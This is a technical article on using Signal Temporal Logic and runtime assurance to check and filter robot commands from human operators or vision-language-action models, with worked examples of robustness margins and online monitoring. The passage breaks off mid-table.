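# Signal Temporal Logic as a runtime rulebook for robots commanded by people or learned models

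## Runtime assurance: checking a robot's commands from outside the controller

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for timed rules about measured quantities, such as "if a person comes within 1.5 metres, slow down within half a second". One program can check such a rule while a robot runs, and another can change the robot's commands to keep it within the rule. Changing the commands is part of runtime assurance, which means monitoring a controller that nobody has proved safe and intervening when a safety rule is about to be broken. Baird and Coogan combined STL with runtime assurance for general control systems in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*.

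A wheeled robot rolls down a corridor towards a person who is standing still. Its commands may come from somebody with a joystick or from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "go to the kitchen" into motor commands. Either way, the person in the corridor needs the robot to stop in time.

### State, dynamics and commands

A robot's state is the set of numbers that, together with its future commands, determine how it will move. The corridor robot needs only two: its speed v and the distance d from its front bumper to a stop line half a metre short of the person. The dynamics, f, describe how commands change the state. If time is divided into equal steps, their general form is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u is the command.

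Suppose the robot's command is an acceleration between −1 and +1 metres per second squared, held for a tenth of a second. While the robot rolls forward, its dynamics are then

d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.1 v(t) − 0.005 u(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 u(t)

A signal is any quantity that a sensor measures or a program computes over time, such as v or d. A trace is the record of the signals up to some moment. A controller is a program that computes commands from the state. "Command source" means either a controller or the person with the joystick, since both fill the same place in the loop. The nominal command is what the source proposes, before any check or change. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on the field, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) call this the desired input, and they call the input that reaches the machine the actual input.

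### Why the check sits outside the controller

Nobody can show in advance that a person or a learned controller will give only safe commands in every situation the robot may meet. There are no equations to analyse for a person, and Baird and Coogan point out that learned controllers often have no simple mathematical representation. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) treat neural networks as untrustworthy from the start because a network can fail on scenes unlike its training data, an attacker can mislead it with small changes to the image, and its answers can arrive late when the usual software and hardware are designed for average rather than worst-case speed.

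Testing alone gives limited assurance. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, cites a test of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, in a version that uses a single outside camera. Changes to the camera view cut its success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. According to the survey, 20 independent trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 13.9%. After 50 such trials, the figure is 5.8%. By the same formula, lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result applies only to the conditions tested.

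Engineers therefore put a separate check between the command source and the motors. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a function that takes the current state and the desired input and returns the actual input. Its first aim is to keep the system safe, and its second is to stay as close to the desired input as safety permits. The command source can be a person, as with the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of a dive, or a learned model. The check does not depend on how the command source works, so a more complex source does not make the check's proof harder, and engineers need not repeat the proof when they replace the joystick with the VLA.

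Hobbs and colleagues do not present the check as a substitute for some confidence in the controller. The proof also applies only to a model of the robot, so the guarantee no longer holds if, for example, the floor is wet and the brakes grip less than the model assumes.

The check must also account for future states. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy every constraint now from states from which the system can keep satisfying them. Their example is a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit the wall but cannot stop in time. For the corridor robot, full braking from speed v takes v²/2 metres. The robot obeys the stop line as long as d is at least 0, but it is safe only if d is at least v²/2. At 1 metre per second with a gap of 0.4 metres, it has not yet broken the rule, but it needs 0.5 metres to stop and will cross the line.

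### Monitor, switch, filter

Such a check can do three different jobs, which people often confuse. A monitor reports, a switch transfers control from the command source to a backup controller, and a filter alters the command. Suppose the gap is 0.6 metres, the speed is 1 metre per second, and the driver commands full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the three jobs have the following results.

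| Job | Command that reaches the motors | New gap and speed | Gap needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | +1 (unchanged, with a warning) | 0.495 m, 1.1 m/s | 0.605 m |
| Switch | −1 (full braking) | 0.505 m, 0.9 m/s | 0.405 m |
| Filter | 0 (hold the speed) | 0.500 m, 1.0 m/s | 0.500 m |

With the monitor alone, the robot will now cross the line whatever anyone does. A warning one step earlier helps if a driver can react to it, but Gao and colleagues state plainly that detection cannot prevent harm unless some component has the authority and time to intervene.

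The standard form of the switch is the simplex architecture, which engineers first built to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti and colleagues describe it as a high-performance but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a safety monitor that chooses between them. The simplest algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues give computes the state that the nominal command would produce. If that state is safe, the program sends the command; otherwise, it sends the backup command. The backup leads from any safe state to another safe state, so a robot that starts safe always has a safe command available.

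The backup need not be able to do the robot's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to simplex. It makes the scheme practical, because a braking routine is far easier to verify than a navigator. The backup does have to suit the machine. Stopping is usually a good backup for a wheeled robot, but Gao and colleagues note that a legged robot may fall over if it freezes in mid-stride.

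The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the driver. An unlatched switch returns it as soon as the nominal command is safe again. In the corridor, with the driver still pushing full forward, this produces six steps of hard braking, one step of full acceleration, and then more braking. This repeated switching, called chatter, wears out actuators and alarms passengers. A latched switch stays with the backup until a separate release condition holds, such as a set time or a human decision.

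Nesti and colleagues built a simplex system on a rover similar to the one in the corridor, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini with a camera and a LiDAR (a laser range sensor). The neural driver ran under Linux. The monitor and the backup ran in an isolated partition of the same chip, so that a crash, delay or intrusion on the Linux side could not affect them. It is hard to write equations that cover every dangerous situation for such a vehicle, so the monitor used a safety envelope, a set of configurable limits on quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles. They report that the backup prevented faults that came from the neural driver. Such an envelope is practical, but it is weaker than a proof that the backup can always recover.

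Switching to a backup controller restricts where the untrusted controller can operate, as well as making the robot's motion less smooth. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the untrusted controller can operate only within the region from which the backup is certain to recover. If engineers estimate that region cautiously, the backup takes over early and often. The paper's method for mobile robots keeps several backup controllers and computes the recoverable region for the current context while the robot runs. In tests, the robot stayed safe under injected faults and when controlled by a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

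A filter gives the driver more freedom. It picks the safe command closest to the nominal command, which in the table means holding the speed. Because the filter interferes so little, one step later the gap is exactly the stopping distance, and full braking is the only safe command left. Designers can make the intervention less abrupt by having the limit take effect earlier, which leaves the driver somewhat less freedom.

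The sources disagree on which method is more prone to chatter. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and say that filters built on smooth constraints avoid it, but Jäger and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of filters. Both may be right about the systems they have in mind, because the smooth behaviour holds for an idealised model, while a real filter recomputes the command at intervals. Many authors, including Hobbs and colleagues, also use "safety filter" for the switch, but here a filter always means a program that alters the command.

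### Rules that need a memory

Every rule so far has dealt with a forbidden region, a set of states that the robot must never enter. Checking such a rule at any instant requires only the current state. Control engineers call it an invariance condition because the state must always remain inside the permitted set.

Many practical rules depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. Baird and Coogan give the example of a temperature that may exceed a threshold for no more than 2 seconds in any 4-second window. Suppose the threshold is 75 degrees and two motors are both at 80 degrees. The first went over the threshold half a second ago after a long cool spell, so it may stay hot for another 1.5 seconds. The second has been over it for 2 seconds and must cool at once. A limit on the current temperature alone would treat both motors the same. The rule about the approaching person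 also depends on the past. Whether a robot moving fast 1.2 metres from someone is in breach depends on how long ago the person came within 1.5 metres.

The temperature rule needs little memory. If the sensor delivers a reading every half second, a 4-second window holds eight readings, of which at most four may be hot. A monitor can judge each new reading by storing only "hot" or "cool" for the previous seven. Baird and Coogan rely on the fact that when a rule depends on only a finite stretch of the trace, the check has to revisit only a finite stretch of the past.

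Baird and Coogan mention earlier work that turns such a rule back into a forbidden region by treating a slice of recent history as the state of a larger system. In the example, each state then contains eight temperatures instead of one, and the forbidden region is the set of eight-reading histories with more than four hot readings. The rule becomes an ordinary invariance condition again, but the space has eight times as many dimensions, and safe regions are hard to compute in high-dimensional spaces.

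The filter needs more than a record of how long the motor has been hot, because motors cool slowly. If a motor takes a full second to drop below 75 degrees after the power goes off, the filter must cut the power while at least a second of the 2-second allowance remains. It has to account for cooling time just as it accounts for stopping distance.

The English sentence is also ambiguous. "No more than 2 seconds" may mean the total hot time in the window or the longest unbroken stretch. A motor that is hot for 2 seconds, cool for half a second and hot for another 1.5 seconds passes on the second reading but fails on the first, because the total is 3.5 seconds. The choice matters when writing the rule in STL, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" but none that adds up time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds such an operator.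 To show the need for it, the paper cites an electrical standard, IEEE 1547-2018, which limits voltage above 1.7 times the nominal peak to a total of 1.6 milliseconds in any minute.

Chen and colleagues' claim that plain STL cannot express totals at all seems too strong for sampled signals and short windows, where one can list every permitted pattern. For example, "at most four of eight readings are hot" means that at least four are cool, which can be written as 70 combinations of four cool readings joined by "or". But at their sampling step of a tenth of a millisecond, a minute contains 600,000 readings, and the list would be impossible to write out.

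### Where the practice stands in 2026

Runtime checks are now commonly discussed in work on learned robots. The survey by Gao and colleagues, from October 2026, divides runtime safety into monitoring, action filtering, and recovery or human takeover, and distinguishes simplex switching from filters that modify a command. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a safety filter between a VLA and its robot as a common approach. Although such a filter may treat commands the same way whatever their source, the paper also reports that each correction can move the robot into situations that the model's training demonstrations did not cover, where the model performs worse.

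Gao and colleagues list two open problems. One is how to combine several safeguards so that their assumptions stay compatible when more than one thing fails. The other is how to decide which safety tests to repeat after an update to the policy, the robot or the monitor. The second seems to conflict with the claim of Hobbs and colleagues that a new driver needs no new proof. Their claim holds if the proof assumes nothing about the driver and the robot's body and sensors stay the same. But many current monitors are learned, or calibrated on the behaviour of one policy, and for those it is better to follow Gao and colleagues and consider which tests to repeat after an update.

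Most filters now proposed for VLAs keep the robot out of forbidden regions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* defines safety as staying inside a set of states. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) filters commands to avoid collisions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets a user state the constraint in ordinary language, but the constraint still defines a set of failure states. According to the same paper, changing the rule usually means redesigning or retraining the filter. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, temporal logic appears mainly as a way to check a robot's plan before the robot starts to move. Timed rules that apply to individual commands, like the one about the hot motor, are still much less common.

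## Signal Temporal Logic: formulas, truth and margins

STL came from people who test electronic circuits. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Nickovic (2004) built it by combining a restricted form of an existing logic for timed events with a fixed mapping that turns continuous values into true-or-false statements. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, explains that simulating several nanoseconds of a circuit with both analogue and digital parts can take hours or days, and that engineers checked the resulting traces with assorted measuring commands and hand-written scripts. With a formal language, one program can check any rule on any trace, including a robot's record of speed and distance.

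STL builds on two older logics. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into system design, places true-or-false statements in order. It can express "the robot eventually docks" but can't set a deadline, and another program must decide what counts as docked. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator, so that "eventually" can become "within 60 seconds". STL keeps the timed operators and replaces the true-or-false statements with inequalities over measured quantities, such as "the distance to the dock is at most 5 centimetres". The inequalities also make it possible to report by how much a rule is met or broken. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) points out that a yes-or-no answer treats a speed just over the limit the same as one far over it, although noise or a small modelling error could account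 for the first.

### Grammar and truth

The basic unit is the predicate, an inequality f(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the signal values at one instant. Most comparisons fit this form: v ≤ 0.25, for example, is 0.25 − v ≥ 0. Larger formulas grow from predicates by this grammar:

φ ::= true | f(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ and φ | φ until[a,b] φ

Here φ stands for any formula, the vertical bars separate the permitted ways of building one, and a and b are times in seconds. The other operators are abbreviations. "φ or ψ" means that φ and ψ are not both false, and "φ → ψ" (if φ, then ψ) means "(not φ) or ψ". "Eventually[a,b] φ" means "true until[a,b] φ", and "always[a,b] φ" means that "not φ" never holds in the interval. Papers usually write F or ◇ for "eventually" and G or □ for "always".

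Whether a formula holds depends on the trace and on the time t at which one evaluates it:

- A predicate holds at t if the signal values at t make the inequality true.
- "Not φ" holds at t if φ does not.
- "φ and ψ" holds at t if both parts do.
- "φ until[a,b] ψ" holds at t if ψ holds at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds at every instant from t up to, but not including, t′.

"Eventually[a,b] φ" is true at time t if φ holds at least once between t + a and t + b, and "always[a,b] φ" is true if φ holds throughout that interval. Each interval is relative to the time at which its operator is evaluated. When one timed operator is nested inside another, the inner interval is therefore measured from each instant in the outer interval.

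Authors differ over the end points of "until". In Maler and Ničković's version, φ need not hold at t itself. If φ means "the gripper holds the cup", their version accepts a trace that starts with an empty gripper, while the version above rejects it. Anyone moving a formula between tools should check which version each tool implements.

### Four robot rules

In the formulas below, d is the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person, and v is the robot's speed in metres per second.

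The simplest rule keeps a distance. For a run of ten minutes it reads

always[0,600] (d ≥ 0.5)

This is a forbidden region, like the stop line in the corridor, and a program can check each instant separately.

Reaching a dock by a deadline needs "eventually". If p is the distance to the dock, the formula is

eventually[0,60] (p ≤ 0.05)

A robot that rolls over the dock after 40 seconds and out the other side also satisfies this. The formula eventually[0,60] always[0,5] (p ≤ 0.05) requires it to stay for five seconds. Swapping the operators gives always[0,60] eventually[0,5] (p ≤ 0.05), which lets the robot leave the dock any number of times, provided it returns within five seconds each time.

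The third rule makes the robot slow down in response to a person:

always[0,1] (d < 1.5 → eventually[0,0.5] always[0,0.5] (v ≤ 0.25))

If somebody is closer than 1.5 metres at any instant of the first second, then within half a second the robot must begin a period of at least half a second in which its speed stays at or below 0.25 metres per second. Without the inner "always", a momentary dip to that speed would satisfy the rule. The outer interval lasts one second to keep the example short, but a real rule would cover the whole run.

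*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes this pattern, in which one signal must react to another within a set time, as a common use of the language. In a circuit example from Maler and Ničković, when a trigger signal rises, a voltage-like signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. This example differs in that the obligation arises once, at the rise, and lapses afterwards.

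The robot rule is stricter than a quick reading suggests, because the obligation arises again at every instant when somebody is near. The robot therefore cannot slow down for half a second and then speed up while the person is still there. At an instant just under half a second before it speeds up, the remaining slow stretch is too short to count, and any later slow stretch would begin after the half-second deadline.

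The last rule is to hold an object until a handover. Let g be the grip force and h the force with which a person pulls on the object, both in newtons:

(g ≥ 5) until[0,30] (h ≥ 2)

The robot must grip with at least 5 newtons until the person pulls with at least 2. "Until" also requires the pull to come within 30 seconds. If nobody pulls on the cup in that time, the robot breaks the rule even if it never lets go. Adding "or always[0,30] (g ≥ 5)" lets the robot also satisfy the rule by keeping its grip for the full 30 seconds.

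### How much of the trace a formula needs

All four formulas refer to the future, so a program cannot in general evaluate them at time t from the readings at t alone. The horizon of a formula is how far beyond t the trace must run. It follows from the grammar:

- The horizon of a predicate is 0.
- "Not φ" has the same horizon as φ.
- "φ and ψ", "φ or ψ" and "φ → ψ" have the larger of the two horizons.
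- "Always[a,b] φ" and "eventually[a,b] φ" have the horizon of φ plus b.
- "φ until[a,b] ψ" has the larger of the two horizons plus b.

The slow-down rule has a horizon of 2 seconds. The speed predicate contributes 0, the inner "always" raises the total to 0.5 seconds, "eventually" raises it to 1, and the outer "always" raises it to 2. The dock rule with the five-second stay has a horizon of 65 seconds.

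Deshmukh and colleagues run the recursion in the other direction, from the outermost operator inwards, to find the span of time over which the values of each part of the formula matter. In the slow-down rule, a monitor needs the distance only from 0 to 1 second but the speed from 0 to 2 seconds. It can use those spans to decide which readings to keep in memory. The verdict may remain undecided until the trace reaches the horizon, and a monitor that runs alongside the robot has to allow for that.

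### Robustness: a margin for every formula

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) begins with two oscillating signals and the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, but one swings well past both limits while the other only just reaches them, so a little noise makes the other break the rule.

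If a signal satisfies a rule, its margin is its distance from the nearest signal that breaks the rule. The distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any instant. Every other signal inside a tube around the original, with a radius equal to the margin, also satisfies the rule. If a signal breaks the rule, its margin is minus the distance to the nearest signal that satisfies the rule.

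Computing that distance directly would require describing every signal that satisfies the formula, which is rarely practical. Fainekos and Pappas therefore define a second number that a program can compute from the formula and the trace alone, starting with the predicates and working outwards. Most later work calls this number robustness. Donzé and Maler restate it for STL. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that turns spoken-style instructions into STL for robot arms, gives the rules for computing it in the following form.

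| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | f(x(t)) − c |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ → ψ | the larger of the value of "not φ" and the value of ψ |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
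| φ until[a,b] ψ | for each t′ from t + a to t + b, the smaller of ψ at t′ and the lowest value of φ before t′; then the largest of these results |

"Always" joins the condition at every instant with "and", so its margin is the minimum, set by the worst instant. "Eventually" joins them with "or", so one good instant is enough and the margin is the maximum. Baird and Coogan's paper on runtime assurance swaps the minimum and maximum, apparently by mistake.

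Fainekos and Pappas prove that a trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. In their account, a result of zero is inconclusive because it doesn't show whether the boundary itself is allowed. Some other authors count zero as satisfied.

If a trace's robustness has size r, any other trace gets the same verdict as long as every predicate's function f stays within r of its original value at every instant. Suppose a program predicts the robot's speed and distance over the next two seconds, with an error that never reaches 0.04 in either unit. If the predicted trace has robustness 0.05, the real one will satisfy the rule too. A filter that chooses commands from predictions can rely on this margin as long as the error bound is true.

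The guarantee applies to the values of the functions f, which need not be raw sensor readings. The corridor robot's stopping rule requires a gap of at least v²/2. At 1 metre per second with a gap of 0.6 metres, the margin is 0.1 metres. If the true speed is 1.1 metres per second, the robot needs 0.605 metres to stop, so a speed error of 0.1 metres per second is enough to eliminate the margin.

The computed number can also understate the true distance, but never overstate it. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that stays at 0 under a rule that its value must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges allow anything between −2 and 2, so the signal has 2 units to spare, but the recursion evaluates each range separately and returns 1. A more extreme case is the rule that at every moment the value must be at least 0 or at most 0. No signal can break this rule,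 yet a signal that stays at 0 gets robustness 0.

If a trace satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always", with "not" applied only to predicates, the two numbers agree. The margin is therefore exact for the distance rule, but it may be too low for the dock, slow-down and handover rules. An error in that direction is tolerable for a safety check, although a filter that relies on the margin may intervene earlier than necessary.

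### The slow-down rule, step by step

Suppose a robot approaches a person and its sensors deliver a reading every half second. The table shows the slow-down rule evaluated from its innermost part outward. "Slow stretch" is the value of always[0,0.5] (v ≤ 0.25), "slow in time" is the value once "eventually[0,0.5]" is put in front of that, and "response" is the value of the whole condition that follows the outer "always". A dash marks a value the rule does not need.

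| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 1.5 | 0.25 − v | Slow stretch | Slow in time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.2 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
| 2.0 | 1.05 | 0.1 | – | 0.15 | – | – | – |

At 0 and 0.5 seconds the person is more than 1.5 metres away, so the condition holds by default, and its margin is the distance beyond 1.5 metres. At 1 second the person is inside the limit and the robot has to respond. Its speed readings at 1.5 and 2 seconds are both under 0.25, by 0.05 and 0.15. The margin of the slow stretch that begins at 1.5 seconds is the smaller of these, 0.05. This stretch begins just within the half second allowed, so it satisfies "eventually".

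The outer "always" takes the smallest of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, so the robot has kept the rule with a robustness of 0.05. In this case the margin is exact, because raising the speed at 1.5 seconds by slightly more than 0.05 would break the rule.

### Metres against metres per second

The minimum in the last step compares two distances in metres, 0.5 and 0.2, with a speed in metres per second, 0.05. If the engineer records speed in centimetres per second instead, the value at 1 second becomes 5 and the minimum becomes 0.2. The robustness quadruples and the most critical moment moves from 1 second to 0.5 seconds, although the robot did the same thing.

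Changing units does not change the sign of the robustness. The guarantee about other traces also still holds, but Donzé and Maler state it with the same r for every predicate, whatever that predicate measures. A robustness of 0.05 therefore covers distance errors below 0.05 metres and speed errors below 0.05 metres per second. If the speeds in the example are correct, the distances could be wrong by almost 0.2 metres without changing the verdict.

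The usual fix is to divide each predicate's value by its own scale before taking any minimum or maximum. A natural choice of scale is the sensor's worst expected error. If distance readings are accurate to 0.1 metres and speed readings to 0.02 metres per second, the three values become 5, 2 and 2.5, and the robustness is 2. The verdict would then withstand sensor errors up to twice the worst expected. If the robustness is above 1, expected sensor error alone cannot change the verdict.

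The scaled robustness depends on the chosen scales. If both sensors were accurate only to 0.05 in their own units, the values would be 10, 4 and 1, and the critical moment would return to 1 second. Engineers can compare two runs only if they used the same scales for both, and an optimiser raising the robustness will work on whichever predicate has the smallest margin after scaling. For a safety rule, scales based on measured sensor errors seem better than scales chosen to make the numbers look similar, because they keep the guarantee meaningful.

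### Everything except the worst instant

The other weakness is that the minimum discards every value except one, and scaling does not fix this. A second robot could meet the same person at the same distances but move at only 0.1 metres per second, speeding up to 0.2 for the last two readings. Its robustness would also be 0.05, but most people would prefer it to the first robot, which was still moving at 0.5 metres per second when it was 1.4 metres from the person.

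*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect on a vehicle that must keep its speed below 10 for 100 time units. The vehicle goes over the limit at time 20, is 5 units over at time 30, recovers at 35, and goes over again from 40 to 45. The robustness falls to −5 during the first violation and stays there through the recovery and the second, less severe violation.

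The worst instant is the right one to report when the question is whether the robot broke the rule. Reporting only that instant leaves out information about the rest of the run, which matters for comparing runs, finding out what went wrong or searching for better commands. Several variants of robustness address this loss, but each has drawbacks.

An average gives every instant some influence. For the first robot, the plain average of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 is 0.25. If that robot slows down one reading later, with speeds of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the three values become 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The robot has now broken the rule, but the average is still positive, at 0.2, so a plain average can't be used to decide whether the rule was kept.

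Other variants add values up instead of taking the largest or smallest. In their review of such work, Chen and colleagues point out a technical drawback of sums, which change when a statement is repeated, even though "and" and "or" do not. Some of these variants therefore restrict where "not" may appear in a formula, and others need special monitoring software.

Smooth variants are closer to the original. An optimiser that searches for good commands needs to know how a small change in each command would change the score. With an exact minimum, only the worst instant has any effect, and the answer can change abruptly when another instant becomes the worst. Torshizi and colleagues replace the maximum of the values x₁, …, xₙ with

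(x₁e^(βx₁) + … + xₙe^(βxₙ)) / (e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

This is a weighted average in which the largest values get most of the weight. For the minimum, they reverse the signs of the values, apply the same formula and reverse the sign of the result. The number β controls how sharply the weight concentrates, and they set it to 30. Using the smooth version throughout the slow-down example gives about 0.055 instead of 0.05.

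The error is small there, but it can reverse a verdict. Suppose an "always" covers three instants with margins of −0.01, 0.03 and 0.03. The exact minimum is −0.01, a violation, but the smooth minimum with β = 30 is about +0.005. Raising β to 100 corrects the sign, giving about −0.009, but also brings the function closer to the abrupt minimum that the optimiser could not use. A sensible approach is to optimise with the smooth minimum and check the result with the exact one.

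### Margins in time

Neither the exact minimum nor its smooth versions measure how close the robot came to being late. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with three signals that must rise above zero at some moment in a window. All three reach the same peak, so they have the same robustness. One is positive for most of the window, one has a single short spike, and one becomes positive just before the window closes, so a slight delay would make it violate the requirement.

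They propose a second measure, time robustness, and call the original one space robustness. The time robustness of a predicate at time t is how long its truth value has already stayed the same or, in a second version, how long it will stay the same. It is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. These values are then combined using the same minima and maxima as before. If the first version gives s, every change between true and false could come later by less than s without altering the verdict. The second version gives the same guarantee for changes that come earlier.

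In the slow-down example, the first robot reached a slow speed at 1.5 seconds, the last moment the rule allowed the slow stretch to begin. Its time robustness against delay is therefore zero, so the run with the same braking one reading later broke the rule, with a space robustness of −0.1. For a robot with slow brakes or a delayed camera, the zero time robustness is a more useful warning than the first run's space robustness of 0.05 metres per second.

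Time robustness jumps whenever a predicate becomes true or false, which makes it awkward for an optimiser. It also ignores the size of the values, so a robot moving at 0.24 metres per second counts the same as one at a standstill. Donzé and Maler combine the two measures by fixing a space margin, for instance 0.02, and computing how much delay the trace could tolerate while keeping at least that margin. Repeating this for different margins gives a curve of the trade-off between space and time margins. The curve is more informative than either number alone, but a program choosing between two commands needs a further rule to compare their curves.

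*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, a tutorial by Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), treats truth, space robustness and time robustness as alternative outputs for the same monitor, so designers can use different measures for different purposes. They should judge a safety rule by its exact truth value or by a number with the same sign, and can use the other measures to guide the search for commands or help explain a failure afterwards.

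### What plain STL cannot express

Some rules cannot be written in the basic language because a predicate can use signal values from only one instant. "The robot must be slower than it was half a second ago", for example, compares two instants. Donzé and Maler note this limitation and mention a remedy, an operator that shifts a signal in time so that a predicate can use an old value beside the current one.

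A rule that a robot arm must not vibrate at a certain frequency poses another difficulty, because it concerns a pattern over many instants. To handle such rules, Donzé, Maler and colleagues combine temporal logic with frequency analysis in *On temporal logic and signal processing*. They demonstrate the result by recognising features of pieces of music.

The case most relevant to robots is the total time for which something holds, as in the rule for the hot motor. Plain STL can easily limit the longest unbroken hot stretch. With T as the temperature, always[0,600] eventually[0,2] (T ≤ 75) requires a cool moment in every stretch of 2 seconds. To limit the total hot time, however, a plain STL formula would have to list the permitted patterns of hot and cool periods, which soon become too many to write out.

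Cumulative-Time STL (CT-STL), by Chen and colleagues, adds an operator that holds if a formula is true for at least a given total time within an interval. Because the operator sets a minimum, an upper limit on hot time becomes a lower limit on cool time. The limit at 1.7 times the nominal peak is one of several in the electrical standard. In any minute, voltage may also exceed 1.4 times the peak for up to 3 milliseconds in total and 1.3 times for up to 16 milliseconds, and it may never exceed twice the peak. Chen and colleagues write all these limits in a one-line formula that uses the operator three times, turning each allowance above a threshold into a minimum time below it.

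Totals can have margins too. For the motor, the margin is the fourth-largest value of 75 − T among the eight readings in a 4-second window, because at least four readings must be cool. With temperatures of 80, 80, 78, 70, 70, 71, 76 and 72 degrees, the margin is 3, so the rule would still hold if every reading were up to 3 degrees higher. Chen and colleagues prove that the robustness they define for CT-STL agrees with its true-or-false verdicts, and they extend an existing STL monitoring algorithm to compute it as readings arrive. They tried it on a model of a small power grid with a simulated short circuit and on an artificial pancreas, where many brief spells of low blood sugar can add up to a danger that isn't apparent from any one of them.

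## Monitoring a rule before the trace is complete

One second into the slow-down example, a person stands 1.4 metres from the robot, which is still moving at 0.5 metres per second. The robot has another half second to slow down, so the rule is not yet true or false. A monitor that runs while the robot operates must still report something after each reading.

The usual solution is a third verdict. Zhang and colleagues define the three by considering every way in which the trace so far could continue:

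- Satisfied: every continuation satisfies the rule.
- Violated: every continuation breaks the rule.
- Undecided: some continuations satisfy it and others break it.

The verdict can change from undecided to one of the others but never back, because each new reading only removes possible continuations.

Some programs that use the verdict accept only yes or no, so their designers must choose how to count "undecided". Deshmukh and colleagues describe two conventions from earlier work. On the weak view, a rule counts as true if at least one continuation would satisfy it, and on the strong view, only if every continuation would. At 1 second, the slow-down rule is true on the weak view and false on the strong one. The weak view suits a fault log, which should list only violations that are certain, while the strong view suits an acceptance test, which should pass a robot only when no continuation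 could violate the rule.

### Rules that never get a verdict

If every temporal operator in a rule has a time limit, the monitor reaches a verdict by the horizon at the latest. Without time limits, it may never reach one. A single reading below 0.5 refutes "always (d ≥ 0.5)", but no finite trace can confirm it, because the robot could still come too close later. Conversely, one arrival at the dock confirms "eventually (p ≤ 0.05)", but no finite trace can refute it, because the robot could still arrive later.

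"Always eventually (p ≤ 0.05)" requires the robot to keep returning to the dock forever. No finite trace can confirm or refute this, because the robot might still return after any absence and might never return after any visit. A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation could still confirm or refute it. Unlike the first two rules, this one is not monitorable. Adding a deadline makes it monitorable, because "always eventually[0,3600] (p ≤ 0.05)" fails as soon as an hour passes without a visit. It therefore makes sense to give every "eventually" in a robot's rulebook a time limit.

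Deshmukh and colleagues also score several kinds of rule without time limits by treating the trace as though it ended at the latest reading. For "always", the monitor only has to store the lowest value so far. For "always eventually", it stores nothing, because the score equals the latest value of the predicate. The score is the minimum, over all starting times, of the best value from that time onwards. Every one of those stretches includes the latest reading, so none can score below it, and the last stretch contains only that reading. If the predicate is being at the dock, the robot scores above zero while it is there and below zero once it leaves. The score describes only the robot's present position, so it doesn't show whether the robot satisfies the rule.

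### An interval in place of a margin

The three verdicts do not measure how close the robot is to violating the rule. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore compute a robust satisfaction interval, whose ends are the lowest and highest robustness that the finished trace could have. The rule is satisfied if the lower end is above zero and violated if the upper end is below zero.

The calculation follows the ordinary rules for robustness, with an interval in place of each number. At a time already measured, both ends of a predicate's interval equal the known value. At a future time, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest value the predicate could take. Each minimum or maximum applies to the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and "not" reverses the signs of the two ends and swaps them.

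Suppose the robot's speed v always lies between 0 and 1 metre per second. Any unseen value of 0.25 − v must lie between −0.75 and 0.25. The table shows how the slow-down rule's intervals change as readings arrive, using the same names as the earlier calculation.

| Part of the rule | After 1.0 s | After 1.5 s | After 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 − v at 1.5 s | [−0.75, 0.25] | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 − v at 2.0 s | [−0.75, 0.25] | [−0.75, 0.25] | 0.15 |
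| Slow stretch from 1.0 s | [−0.75, −0.25] | −0.25 | −0.25 |
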